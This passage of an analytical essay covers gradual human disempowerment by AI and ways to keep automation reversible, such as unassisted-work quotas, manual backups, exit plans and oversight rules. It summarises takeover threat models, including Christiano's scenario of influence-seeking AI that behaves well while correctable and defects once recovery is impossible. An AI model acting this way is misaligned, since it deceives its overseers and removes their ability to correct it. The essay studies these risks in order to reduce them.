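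Losses that reinforce one another are therefore larger, but not necessarily total. Nobody has measured the ratio, and the reinforcement could even help people. A critical essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), drew replies from several of the paper's authors. In that discussion, the essay's author asked why the economy, culture and the state would not keep one another good, given that they start good. One of the paper's authors agreed that the three are tightly coupled, but thought they could just as easily go wrong together.

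Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism from sociology, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, though people have often organised against technologies they feared. In the example, opposition that grew with each loss would lower the ratio.

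Some of the reversals in earlier sections support Jedlička, since cities banned facial recognition and a union saved 45 jobs. But opponents need ways to apply pressure, such as strikes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken them. They also suggest that AI surveillance could let a state stop protests before they start. It therefore matters a great deal whether opposition comes before AI has these effects. Even Jedlička expects major social conflict, and uses the term *social singularity* for an upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

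### Earlier versions of the argument

The best-known early version of this argument is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who wrote it only when he turned the page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning.

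Kaczynski assumed that machines would one day do everything better than people. He thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions needed to keep society running were too complex for people to make. They would reach this point without deliberately handing over power or having it taken from them. Turning the machines off, he wrote, "would amount to suicide". If people did keep control of the machines, he thought, a tiny elite would control the large systems and no longer need anyone else.

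When Joy raised his worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis meant this as reassurance, but it also describes fairly well how gradual disempowerment would work.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano adds a reason why the machines' decisions might stop being good for people. He notes that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. As AI gets better at hitting targets, the gap between the target and its purpose grows. Investors might own ever more valuable shares while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world.

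Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". In a second, more violent story, training happens to produce AI systems that seek influence. They behave well while people can still correct them, and stop behaving well when a war or a disaster makes recovery impossible. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world would not want them undone, and most of those actors would by then be AI systems.

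In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines software that automates company management. Companies that use it outperform those that don't, and the most automated ones begin trading mainly with each other. They form a *production web* that sells people cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that it does any harm. By the time people agree that it is pursuing the wrong ends, they depend on it for basic needs and cannot stop it. It eventually uses up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

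Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of falling behind. The ending is the same each time because competition drives the process, whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Correcting or shutting down one AI system would therefore not be enough to stop the process.

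But a company whose AI did exactly what its shareholders wanted could also join and compete in the production web, and those shareholders would presumably want to keep drinking water from running out. Critch's story works only if companies' real objectives have drifted from what people want, or if owners cannot act together.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mostly about deterrence between states, covers the idea in a few paragraphs. It argues that companies need AI to keep up with competitors that use it. Markets and infrastructure then come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would cut off people's livelihoods, while people lose the skills to take over. Armies cannot give it up either, because an army without it would lose. The passage gives no new evidence, but the steps are recognisable from flight planning, where NATS's staff could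 handle about 8% of the software's normal load.

| | How people lose control | Does the AI have to be misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski | They come to depend on decisions they cannot make themselves | No, since the machines decide better |
| Christiano | AI pursues measurable targets, and perhaps influence | Yes |
| Critch | Competition favours companies that need no people | To some degree, but correcting single systems is not enough |
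| Hendrycks and colleagues | They cannot switch AI off without ruin | No, dependence is enough |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing them | Not in the usual sense |

*Misaligned* here means an AI does not try to do what the people in charge of it want. Much of the dispute is about how good alignment has to be. In the discussion under the critical essay, Jan Kulveit said his argument still holds if an AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He agreed that the argument fails if "aligned" means the AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

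### Owners and voters keep their rights

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that people would lose economic power as a result. People own the machines, so they receive the income, and AI could invest it for them. If AIs earned wages too, their owners could keep making copies until an AI's pay barely covered the cost of running it, leaving it nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. According to the essay, a small number of people will probably become extremely rich, which is bad but would not disempower everyone.

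Kulveit replied that it is hard to own a share of everything while the economy is being rebuilt. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property also depends on a state to enforce it. If the state takes people's savings, somebody who earns 50,000 in wages and 5,000 from savings loses 9% of their income, while somebody who lives on savings alone would lose all of it.

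Another participant pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. A third replied that these legal limits restrict AIs at least as much as people, so they explain why some people would get richer than others, but not why AIs would get richer than people.

Most people own little, so the essay's outcome would look to them much like Kaczynski's second scenario, in which a small elite no longer needs them.

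The same objection applies to political power. According to the essay, there is no apparent way for Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies to lose control if their AI were aligned. They are few enough to negotiate, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers would warn them of what was coming.

Kulveit answered with the example of the British monarchy. Customs officers have collected money in the king's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in the rates and could spend the proceeds, while today's king has almost no say in either. Kulveit thinks people who nominally run a large institution often serve it more than they direct it. The US tax agency is a modest example, since no commissioner has managed to replace its main taxpayer file.

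Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. That looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift. The Merovingian kings of the Franks are a better example for Kulveit because their power declined over about a century, but it went to officials who wanted it. These histories show that formal authority can become empty, but not that this can happen when nobody is trying to take over.

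One of the paper's authors suggested a way leaders might knowingly give up power. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. If some rulers took such deals, others would have to do the same to keep up.

Voters would keep their rights too, but a vote matters only if the government's forces and officials act on the result. Kulveit sees two possibilities. If a government's AI is loyal to the state as an institution, people may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it is loyal to the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship. The essay's author asked why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official goals, which include protecting its people. A third possibility is that a government divides its AI systems among bodies that check one another, as constitutions now divide human officials.

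### Could handing over decisions be good for people?

The essay's author thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to an aligned AI that makes them better than people do, since people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Someone who hires a good lawyer gives up many decisions but is more likely to get what they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

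This is a good reason not to count every handover as a loss. But the client can dismiss the lawyer, and can ask a second lawyer whether the first is any good. Christiano's investors also have advisers, yet they cannot tell that the advice is bad. Handing over a decision increases people's control if they can find out when it goes wrong and still do something about it. Otherwise, they depend on the AI being right from the start and staying right as circumstances change.

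### Could people deal with the problems as they appear?

Unlike a sudden AI takeover, a gradual loss of influence would leave people time to respond. The essay therefore suggests leaving most of the work until the problem is easier to see, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. Everyone would have a reason to act if their own survival were at stake.

Christiano doubts that there would be a clear moment to act. People would be getting richer, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. Fixing small failures promptly might also prevent the medium-sized failures that would have alarmed people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people had already ceded authority.

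Past reversals support Christiano's view. Organisations mostly took work back after an obvious failure, and Robodebt continued for almost three years after its failure was obvious. Waiting is reasonable when a problem stays reversible, but it is a poor plan for skills and institutions that take decades to rebuild.

The essay also questions whether moderately misaligned AI would last long enough to cause a gradual decline. Carl Shulman had already argued in a comment on *What failure looks like* that it would not. If AI is fairly well aligned, he argued, people will immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and if they have already lost the power to correct it, they will soon lose nearly everything. Shulman was answering Christiano, who had said that he was describing the most likely kind of failure rather than the most likely future, and that he expected, as his median outcome, that people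 would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* gave a different answer, that people might know how to align AI and still not do it. If safer AI performs much worse, companies that use it will lose to companies that don't. A safer AI that cost 1% more would probably still spread easily with some help from regulation, but one that did half as much work might not.

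The essay's author found the hypothesis more convincing than expected. In the most plausible version, dozens of AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, people adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, and leaders distrust each other too much to agree on limits. Even so, the author guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. Neither estimate comes from a model or data, and the gap between them reflects how uncertain the question is.

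### Which parts rest on evidence?

| Premise | Evidence | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Rentier states; states that extended rights and schooling when they needed workers and soldiers | How much would survive if the need disappeared |
| AI removes the need | AI already does many tasks, and some employers cite it when cutting jobs | AI replaces people in nearly all work |
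| Losses reinforce one another | Tobacco companies used their money to sway both laws and opinion | The effect is strong enough to outweigh resistance |
| The loss is permanent | Governments have failed for decades to replace some systems | A whole society becomes unable to change course |

Even the best-supported premise has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly do no paid work. But pensioners vote, and most younger people expect to become pensioners, which gives workers a reason to defend that spending. If nobody worked, that support might weaken, or the habit of looking after people might outlast the reasons it began.

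The last premise has the least support, because no society has yet lost the choice to switch off its automated systems. The oldest systems in earlier sections survived because they were hard to replace, but people still decided to keep paying for them and could have accepted the disruption of switching them off.

Measurement could narrow some of these gaps. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how complicated laws have become. These figures could mislead about how much control people have. One company might let AI make 90% of its decisions but have directors who can overrule any of them, while another might have people formally make every decision but approve whatever the AI suggests.

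*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, has a narrower scope. It used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude on whether they might lead users to believe false things about reality, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Some users, for example, asked Claude to write their romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it and said the messages had not sounded like them.

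Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so companies that train AI on user ratings may be rewarding behaviour that users would later regret.

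Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the rise may partly reflect a change in who sends in ratings. In most cases they could identify only the risk of harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They do not count every lost skill as disempowerment. By their definition, someone who has satellite navigation is no worse off for forgetting how to navigate by the stars, though the US Navy may still need that skill because it has to plan for jammed satellites.

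The study looks at individuals rather than the institutions the hypothesis is about. Somebody could use a chatbot sensibly every day and still lose influence because the tax office, the army and the largest employers no longer needed people.

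## How can a handover be kept reversible, and at what cost?

An institution that no longer needs people for its daily work can still put them back in charge if it keeps staff who can do the work, the equipment they need, an alternative to its present supplier, and a date by which somebody must decide whether to continue with the automated system. All of these cost money while the system is running well, when they look least necessary.

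### One day a week without AI

The most direct protection against deskilling is to require people to do some of their work without AI. Park and colleagues simulated quotas for this unassisted work, assuming an AI 90% as capable as an expert. On their scale, a fully capable person scores 1.

| Share of tasks that people must do without AI | Average human capability in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
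| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

A 20% quota, or one AI-free day in a five-day week, leaves people with 92% more capability than they would have without it. But the starting figure is so low that, by Park and colleagues' own figures, people would still have lost more than two-thirds of their capability. This contradicts their statement that the quota preserves the majority of it. A 40% quota is needed to raise capability above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient.

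One estimate is that workers lose about 20% of their output on a day without AI, which is 4% of a five-day week's output for one AI-free day and 8% for two. The loss will rise as AI improves. A worker who produces three times as much with AI would lose 13% of the week's output with one AI-free day and 27% with two.

Breakdowns have the same effect as a quota. In the simulations, capability settled at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. An organisation with a very reliable system could therefore switch it off now and then, when an interruption would do little harm.

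It also has to choose who practises. Huang and Vishnoi give a formula for the skill of someone who always delegates the same share of tasks, p:

long-run skill = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

Here Δ is the strength of forgetting, usually set at 2. Suppose everyone at a benefits agency decides a fifth of their cases by hand. Each person's skill settles at 0.11. If instead a fifth of the staff decide all their cases by hand and the rest decide none that way, the amount of manual work is the same, but those few approach perfect skill and the average is 0.2. By this formula, concentrating the practice raises average skill when Δ is above 1 and lowers it when Δ is below 1. Nobody knows the figure for caseworkers, but a small group of experts can also teach. In Park and colleagues' model, recovering from complete dependence takes 2.8 times as long when an institution has almost no capacity left for relearning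 as when it has kept a good deal.

### Changing the habit of relying on AI

A quota has to work against people's habit of delegating more whenever the AI does better work. Huang and Vishnoi prove that making people slower to change how much they delegate helps some of them and harms others. Those who are less skilled than the AI benefit because they have longer to learn before they hand over most of their work. It harms people who are better than the AI but already rely on it heavily, because they take longer to stop and their skill fades in the meantime.

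Huang and Vishnoi propose a one-sided rule under which people would cut their reliance on the AI faster, for example twice as fast, whenever their own work turned out better than the AI's. More people then keep their skills. But it follows from their equations that the rule helps only people who start out more skilled than the AI. Someone who starts out less skilled and is drifting into dependence, like most trainees, never outperforms the AI and so never gets the evidence that would make them cut back.

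Adding a penalty to each use of AI, such as a fee, a delay or a form to fill in, does help trainees in Huang and Vishnoi's model. Without a penalty, a person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates a fifth of the work to an AI with a skill of 0.8 ends up with no skill. The model scores work by the square of its distance from perfection, so the AI's work scores 0.04. A penalty of 0.21 raises that to 0.25, which makes this AI as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5, and the same person then ends up fully skilled. In the meantime, they turn in worse work than the AI would have done. Huang and Vishnoi did not test any of these rules on real people.

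Designing the AI to keep users thinking for themselves might be a cheaper way to preserve their skills. Battu suggests systems that ask for the user's own diagnosis before showing an answer. The best evidence that this can work comes from the Turkish school experiment, in which a tutor version of GPT-4 gave hints instead of answers. The redesign has to come early, because an organisation that has fallen below the threshold in Battu's model also needs apprenticeships or retraining to recover.

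### What pilots practise

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued safety alerts in 2013 and 2017 recommending more manual flying by airline pilots when the workload is low. Park and colleagues cite these alerts as a precedent for quotas, but the precedent is weak because the alerts are advice and set no minimum share of flying time to be flown by hand. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general reported that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it is hard to tell whether the advice had any effect.

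Flying by hand on a quiet day may also be the wrong practice, because the pilots in the Boeing 747 study had more trouble with the mental tasks than with the controls. Airlines already send pilots to a simulator at least once a year, and an instructor there can switch off the map display so that they rehearse those tasks. Drills like these probably suit control rooms and benefits offices better than a quota of ordinary cases, which seldom include the failures people would have to handle.

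### The search for an analogue backup

Skilled crews restored Ukraine's power in 2015 partly because they could operate breakers on site. An analogue backup, such as a hand-operated switch, works without software, so an intruder on the network cannot reach it. Some US senators wanted similar protection at home and introduced a bill in June 2016. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on a later version of the bill, notes that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities do. Utility Dive reported that the later version would provide for tests of "analog and nondigital control systems".

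Congress passed the bill in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act, which the House had approved by 377 votes to 48, according to SecurityWeek. According to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*, the bill required the national laboratories to run a two-year pilot programme with energy companies to look for new kinds of vulnerability and evaluate ways to isolate the most critical control systems. It also required a working group to evaluate the technology and write an engineering strategy.

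According to the Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* (2022), 35 organisations took part in the group's work. They described 20 categories of vulnerability in industrial control systems, drew up a model design for electricity companies' control networks, and published the strategy in June 2022. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* adds a searchable table of more than 75 security standards. Neither source lists an analogue backup installed at a utility. Some findings may be unpublished, because under the bill, freedom of information laws did not cover information that companies shared.

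The programme could not have installed many backups anyway. The bill authorised 11.5 million dollars, or a few hundred dollars for each of the country's tens of thousands of substations. Companies joined voluntarily, and the bill gave no agency new powers to regulate them. So although the programme grew out of a proposal for hand-operated breakers, it mainly produced good advice on cybersecurity. The strategy does include having engineers design systems so that an attack does less damage, which could include keeping manual controls. The Department of Energy continues that work in its plan for 2026 to 2030, alongside a programme to secure the AI that helps operate and defend energy systems.

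### Backups that exist only on paper

A backup that nobody uses can stop working without anyone noticing. If hand-operated switches each have a 5% chance of seizing up every year and nobody tests them, 40% will be useless after ten years. With yearly testing and repair, never more than about 5% will be. Backup plans decay too. The air traffic company NATS lost part of its manual fallback when its supplier rewrote the software, and found out only after the failure of 2023.

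Operators can keep a handover reversible by running the backup under real conditions and recording how much of the load it carries. A utility could operate a few substations by hand for one day each year, without telling the crews the date in advance. This requires overtime pay and could cause an outage, so it makes sense to start on days of low demand. A signed written plan costs much less, and an inspector who reads only documents cannot tell whether the backup has actually been tested.

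### Planning to leave a supplier

The Post Office stayed with Horizon because it had no other system ready each time the contract ran out. An exit plan addresses this problem. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have one.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets exit rules for outside computing services that support a bank's critical or important functions. Before signing a contract, the bank must consider whether it could replace the supplier. It must identify an alternative, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, and test and periodically review that plan. The contract must oblige the old supplier to keep working through a transition period. Banks also keep a register of their outside computing contracts for supervisors, and in November 2025 the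 EU's financial authorities named 19 technology companies, including the largest cloud providers, as critical enough to oversee directly.

Keeping a handover reversible mostly takes staff time, test migrations and keeping data in a form that another system can read. DORA has applied for less than two years, so there is little evidence yet of how well the plans work in a real exit. A plan cannot create an alternative where none exists. If the Post Office had been under such a rule, it would have learned earlier that nobody else could run its branches, and might have started on a replacement sooner.

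Some organisations go further and use two suppliers at once. DORA allows banks to do this but does not require it. A second supplier strengthens the buyer's position in negotiations and makes switching faster. It also protects against failure, but less so if both suppliers depend on the same facilities or software. If each has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year and the two are independent, both will fail in the same year about once in 2,500 years. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a data centre that both use, they will fail together about once a century. The backup at NATS ran the same software as the main system and failed on the same flight plan.

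A bank can satisfy DORA without returning control to people. If it uses one company's AI to check payments for fraud, it can prepare to switch to another company's AI or to bring the work in-house, where software can still do it. Neither change gives the bank more people who can judge a suspicious payment. Over time it may have fewer, because a service with two suppliers stops less often, so employees get less practice and managers see less reason to pay for reserve staff.

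### Dates that force a decision

Many systems survive because nobody has to decide whether to keep them. With an expiry date, a contract or legal permission instead ends on a fixed day unless somebody renews it. Such dates helped Paris take back its water and Parliament curb the East India Company. Since 1977, Texas has applied the idea to its state agencies, which typically close after twelve years unless the legislature votes to keep them. Legislators have kept most of them, which may be because most were worth keeping or because closing them seemed too disruptive.

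An expiry date counters inertia only if the arrangement ends when nobody acts. Some expiry dates let the arrangement continue by default. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's main law on AI, gives the European Commission certain powers for five years. These powers then continue for another five unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object at least three months before the first period ends.

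An organisation must also have a realistic option to end the arrangement, which the Post Office did not have. If a replacement would take three years to build, the organisation has to review a ten-year contract by the end of the seventh year. Organisations that run pilots before deployment can set the first review date before they depend on the system.

Short contracts cost more per year. A supplier that spends 20 million setting up a system can recover it at 2 million a year over ten years, but needs 4 million a year over five. The buyer pays the extra 2 million a year for an earlier chance to leave, which is worthwhile only if it might take that chance.

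### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

An organisation that is free to end a contract may still have nobody who can overrule the system day to day. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of that rule, requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024).

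No organisation has to comply with the rule yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the rule will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

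The amended law also exempts systems in use before those dates, unless their design changes significantly later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a private bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 might never have to comply if it keeps the design the same. This gives companies a reason not to change old systems, which adds to the lock-in that oversight is supposed to limit.

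In infrastructure such as electricity, the high-risk rules apply to "safety components". Under another amendment, AI used only for efficiency or automation no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that decides which power plants run might or might not count as a safety component under this test.

Even where it applies, Article 14 protects only part of what a return to human control would need. It guarantees a way to stop the machine but does not require staff who could take over its work. A benefits agency could comply fully with one trained overseer, a stop button and no caseworkers. Stopping a factory robot usually makes people safer, but if this agency stopped its software, claimants would go without money.

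### Overseers who approve everything

A person who can overrule a machine may rarely check its work closely enough to do so. Only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, and Park and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of non-expert physicians accepted an AI's wrong diagnosis. One specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* said that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

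Article 14 addresses this by requiring suppliers to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that the duty is hard to enforce. They are probably right, since an overseer with 300 cases to approve in a morning can be aware of the bias and still have no time to counteract it.

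For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the law also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each misses 40% of false matches and they judge independently, both will miss only 16%. If the second person sees the first one's approval and trusts it, both will miss close to 40%. Where this check would be disproportionate, national or EU law can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of these systems.

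Planting errors, as Yin and colleagues proposed, is a better safeguard than awareness. Airport X-ray machines already insert images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags and record whether the screener notices. An agency that planted errors in benefit claims would know what share of mistakes its overseers catch, and could give them fewer cases if the share was low. If one case in twenty contained a planted error, reviewing those cases would take about 5% of the overseers' time.

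### When the human is the danger

People can also make things worse by taking control. Suppose an AI decides 95 cases in 100 correctly. An overseer who corrects three of its five mistakes but wrongly overturns four of its good decisions leaves only 94 correct. An agency that counts only the mistakes its overseers catch won't notice this, so it also has to check the decisions they overturned.

Practising without automation can also harm people. If AI raises the share of colonoscopies that find an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points, as the combined trials suggest, then doctors who examine 200 of every 1,000 patients without it will find an adenoma in about 16 fewer patients than they would have with it. Doctors can avoid most of that harm by practising on recorded examinations. Where speed matters more than judgement, people can set limits in advance and let a machine apply them, as stock exchanges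 do with circuit breakers.

This is a good objection to putting people back into every decision, but a weaker one to keeping them able to take over, because an organisation can usually preserve that ability with simulators, old cases and a small group of specialists. Where practice on real cases is unavoidable, the people who bear the extra risk should at least know about it.

### Who would pay for this voluntarily?

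A careful organisation may lose business to a careless one. Suppose practice costs 4% of output in an industry where firms keep 5% of sales as profit. If only one firm practises, it gives up most of its profit. If a rule makes every firm practise, prices can rise by about 4% and profits recover, so customers pay for the protection. Whether a measure needs such a rule depends on who benefits from it.

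| Measure | Who pays | Who benefits | Is a common rule needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills for an organisation's own outages | The organisation | Mostly the organisation | Seldom |
| Training people whom rivals could hire | The employer | The whole industry | Yes |
| Manual backups in power networks | The utility | Mostly its customers | Yes |
| A second supplier | The buyer | Mostly the buyer | Seldom |
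| Exit plans at large banks | The bank | The bank, its customers and other banks | Yes |
| Human oversight of decisions about people | The organisation using the system | The people it decides about | Yes |

The problem is clearest in power networks. During an outage, a utility loses the revenue from the electricity it fails to sell, while estimates of the harm to its customers are often dozens of times higher. Companies that join a voluntary programme such as the American one therefore spend money mainly for other people's benefit. DORA avoids this by binding every bank in the EU at once, though it does not bind their competitors elsewhere.

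In Battu's model, a firm values the ability to handle unfamiliar problems less than society does, because some of the benefit goes to others. With Battu's illustrative numbers, the firm does best by using as much AI as it can and losing that ability completely. Society would do best with a little under half as much AI, which would mean giving up about a sixth of the immediate benefit. The numbers are invented, so only the direction of the gap between the two levels of AI use is meaningful. A tax on automation would narrow the gap by slowing the handover, but would not by itself keep people practised at doing the work.

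Expiry dates have a similar problem within government, because the officials who sign a shorter contract deal with its drawbacks, while their successors get the chance to leave. A general law limiting the length of such contracts would help, because officials could not waive the limit when a supplier offered a better price for a longer term.

No common authority can make all armed forces keep people in practice, but each has its own reason to do so, because enemies will try to disable whatever it depends on. The US Navy brought back the sextant though no rule required it, and did not wait for other navies to do the same.
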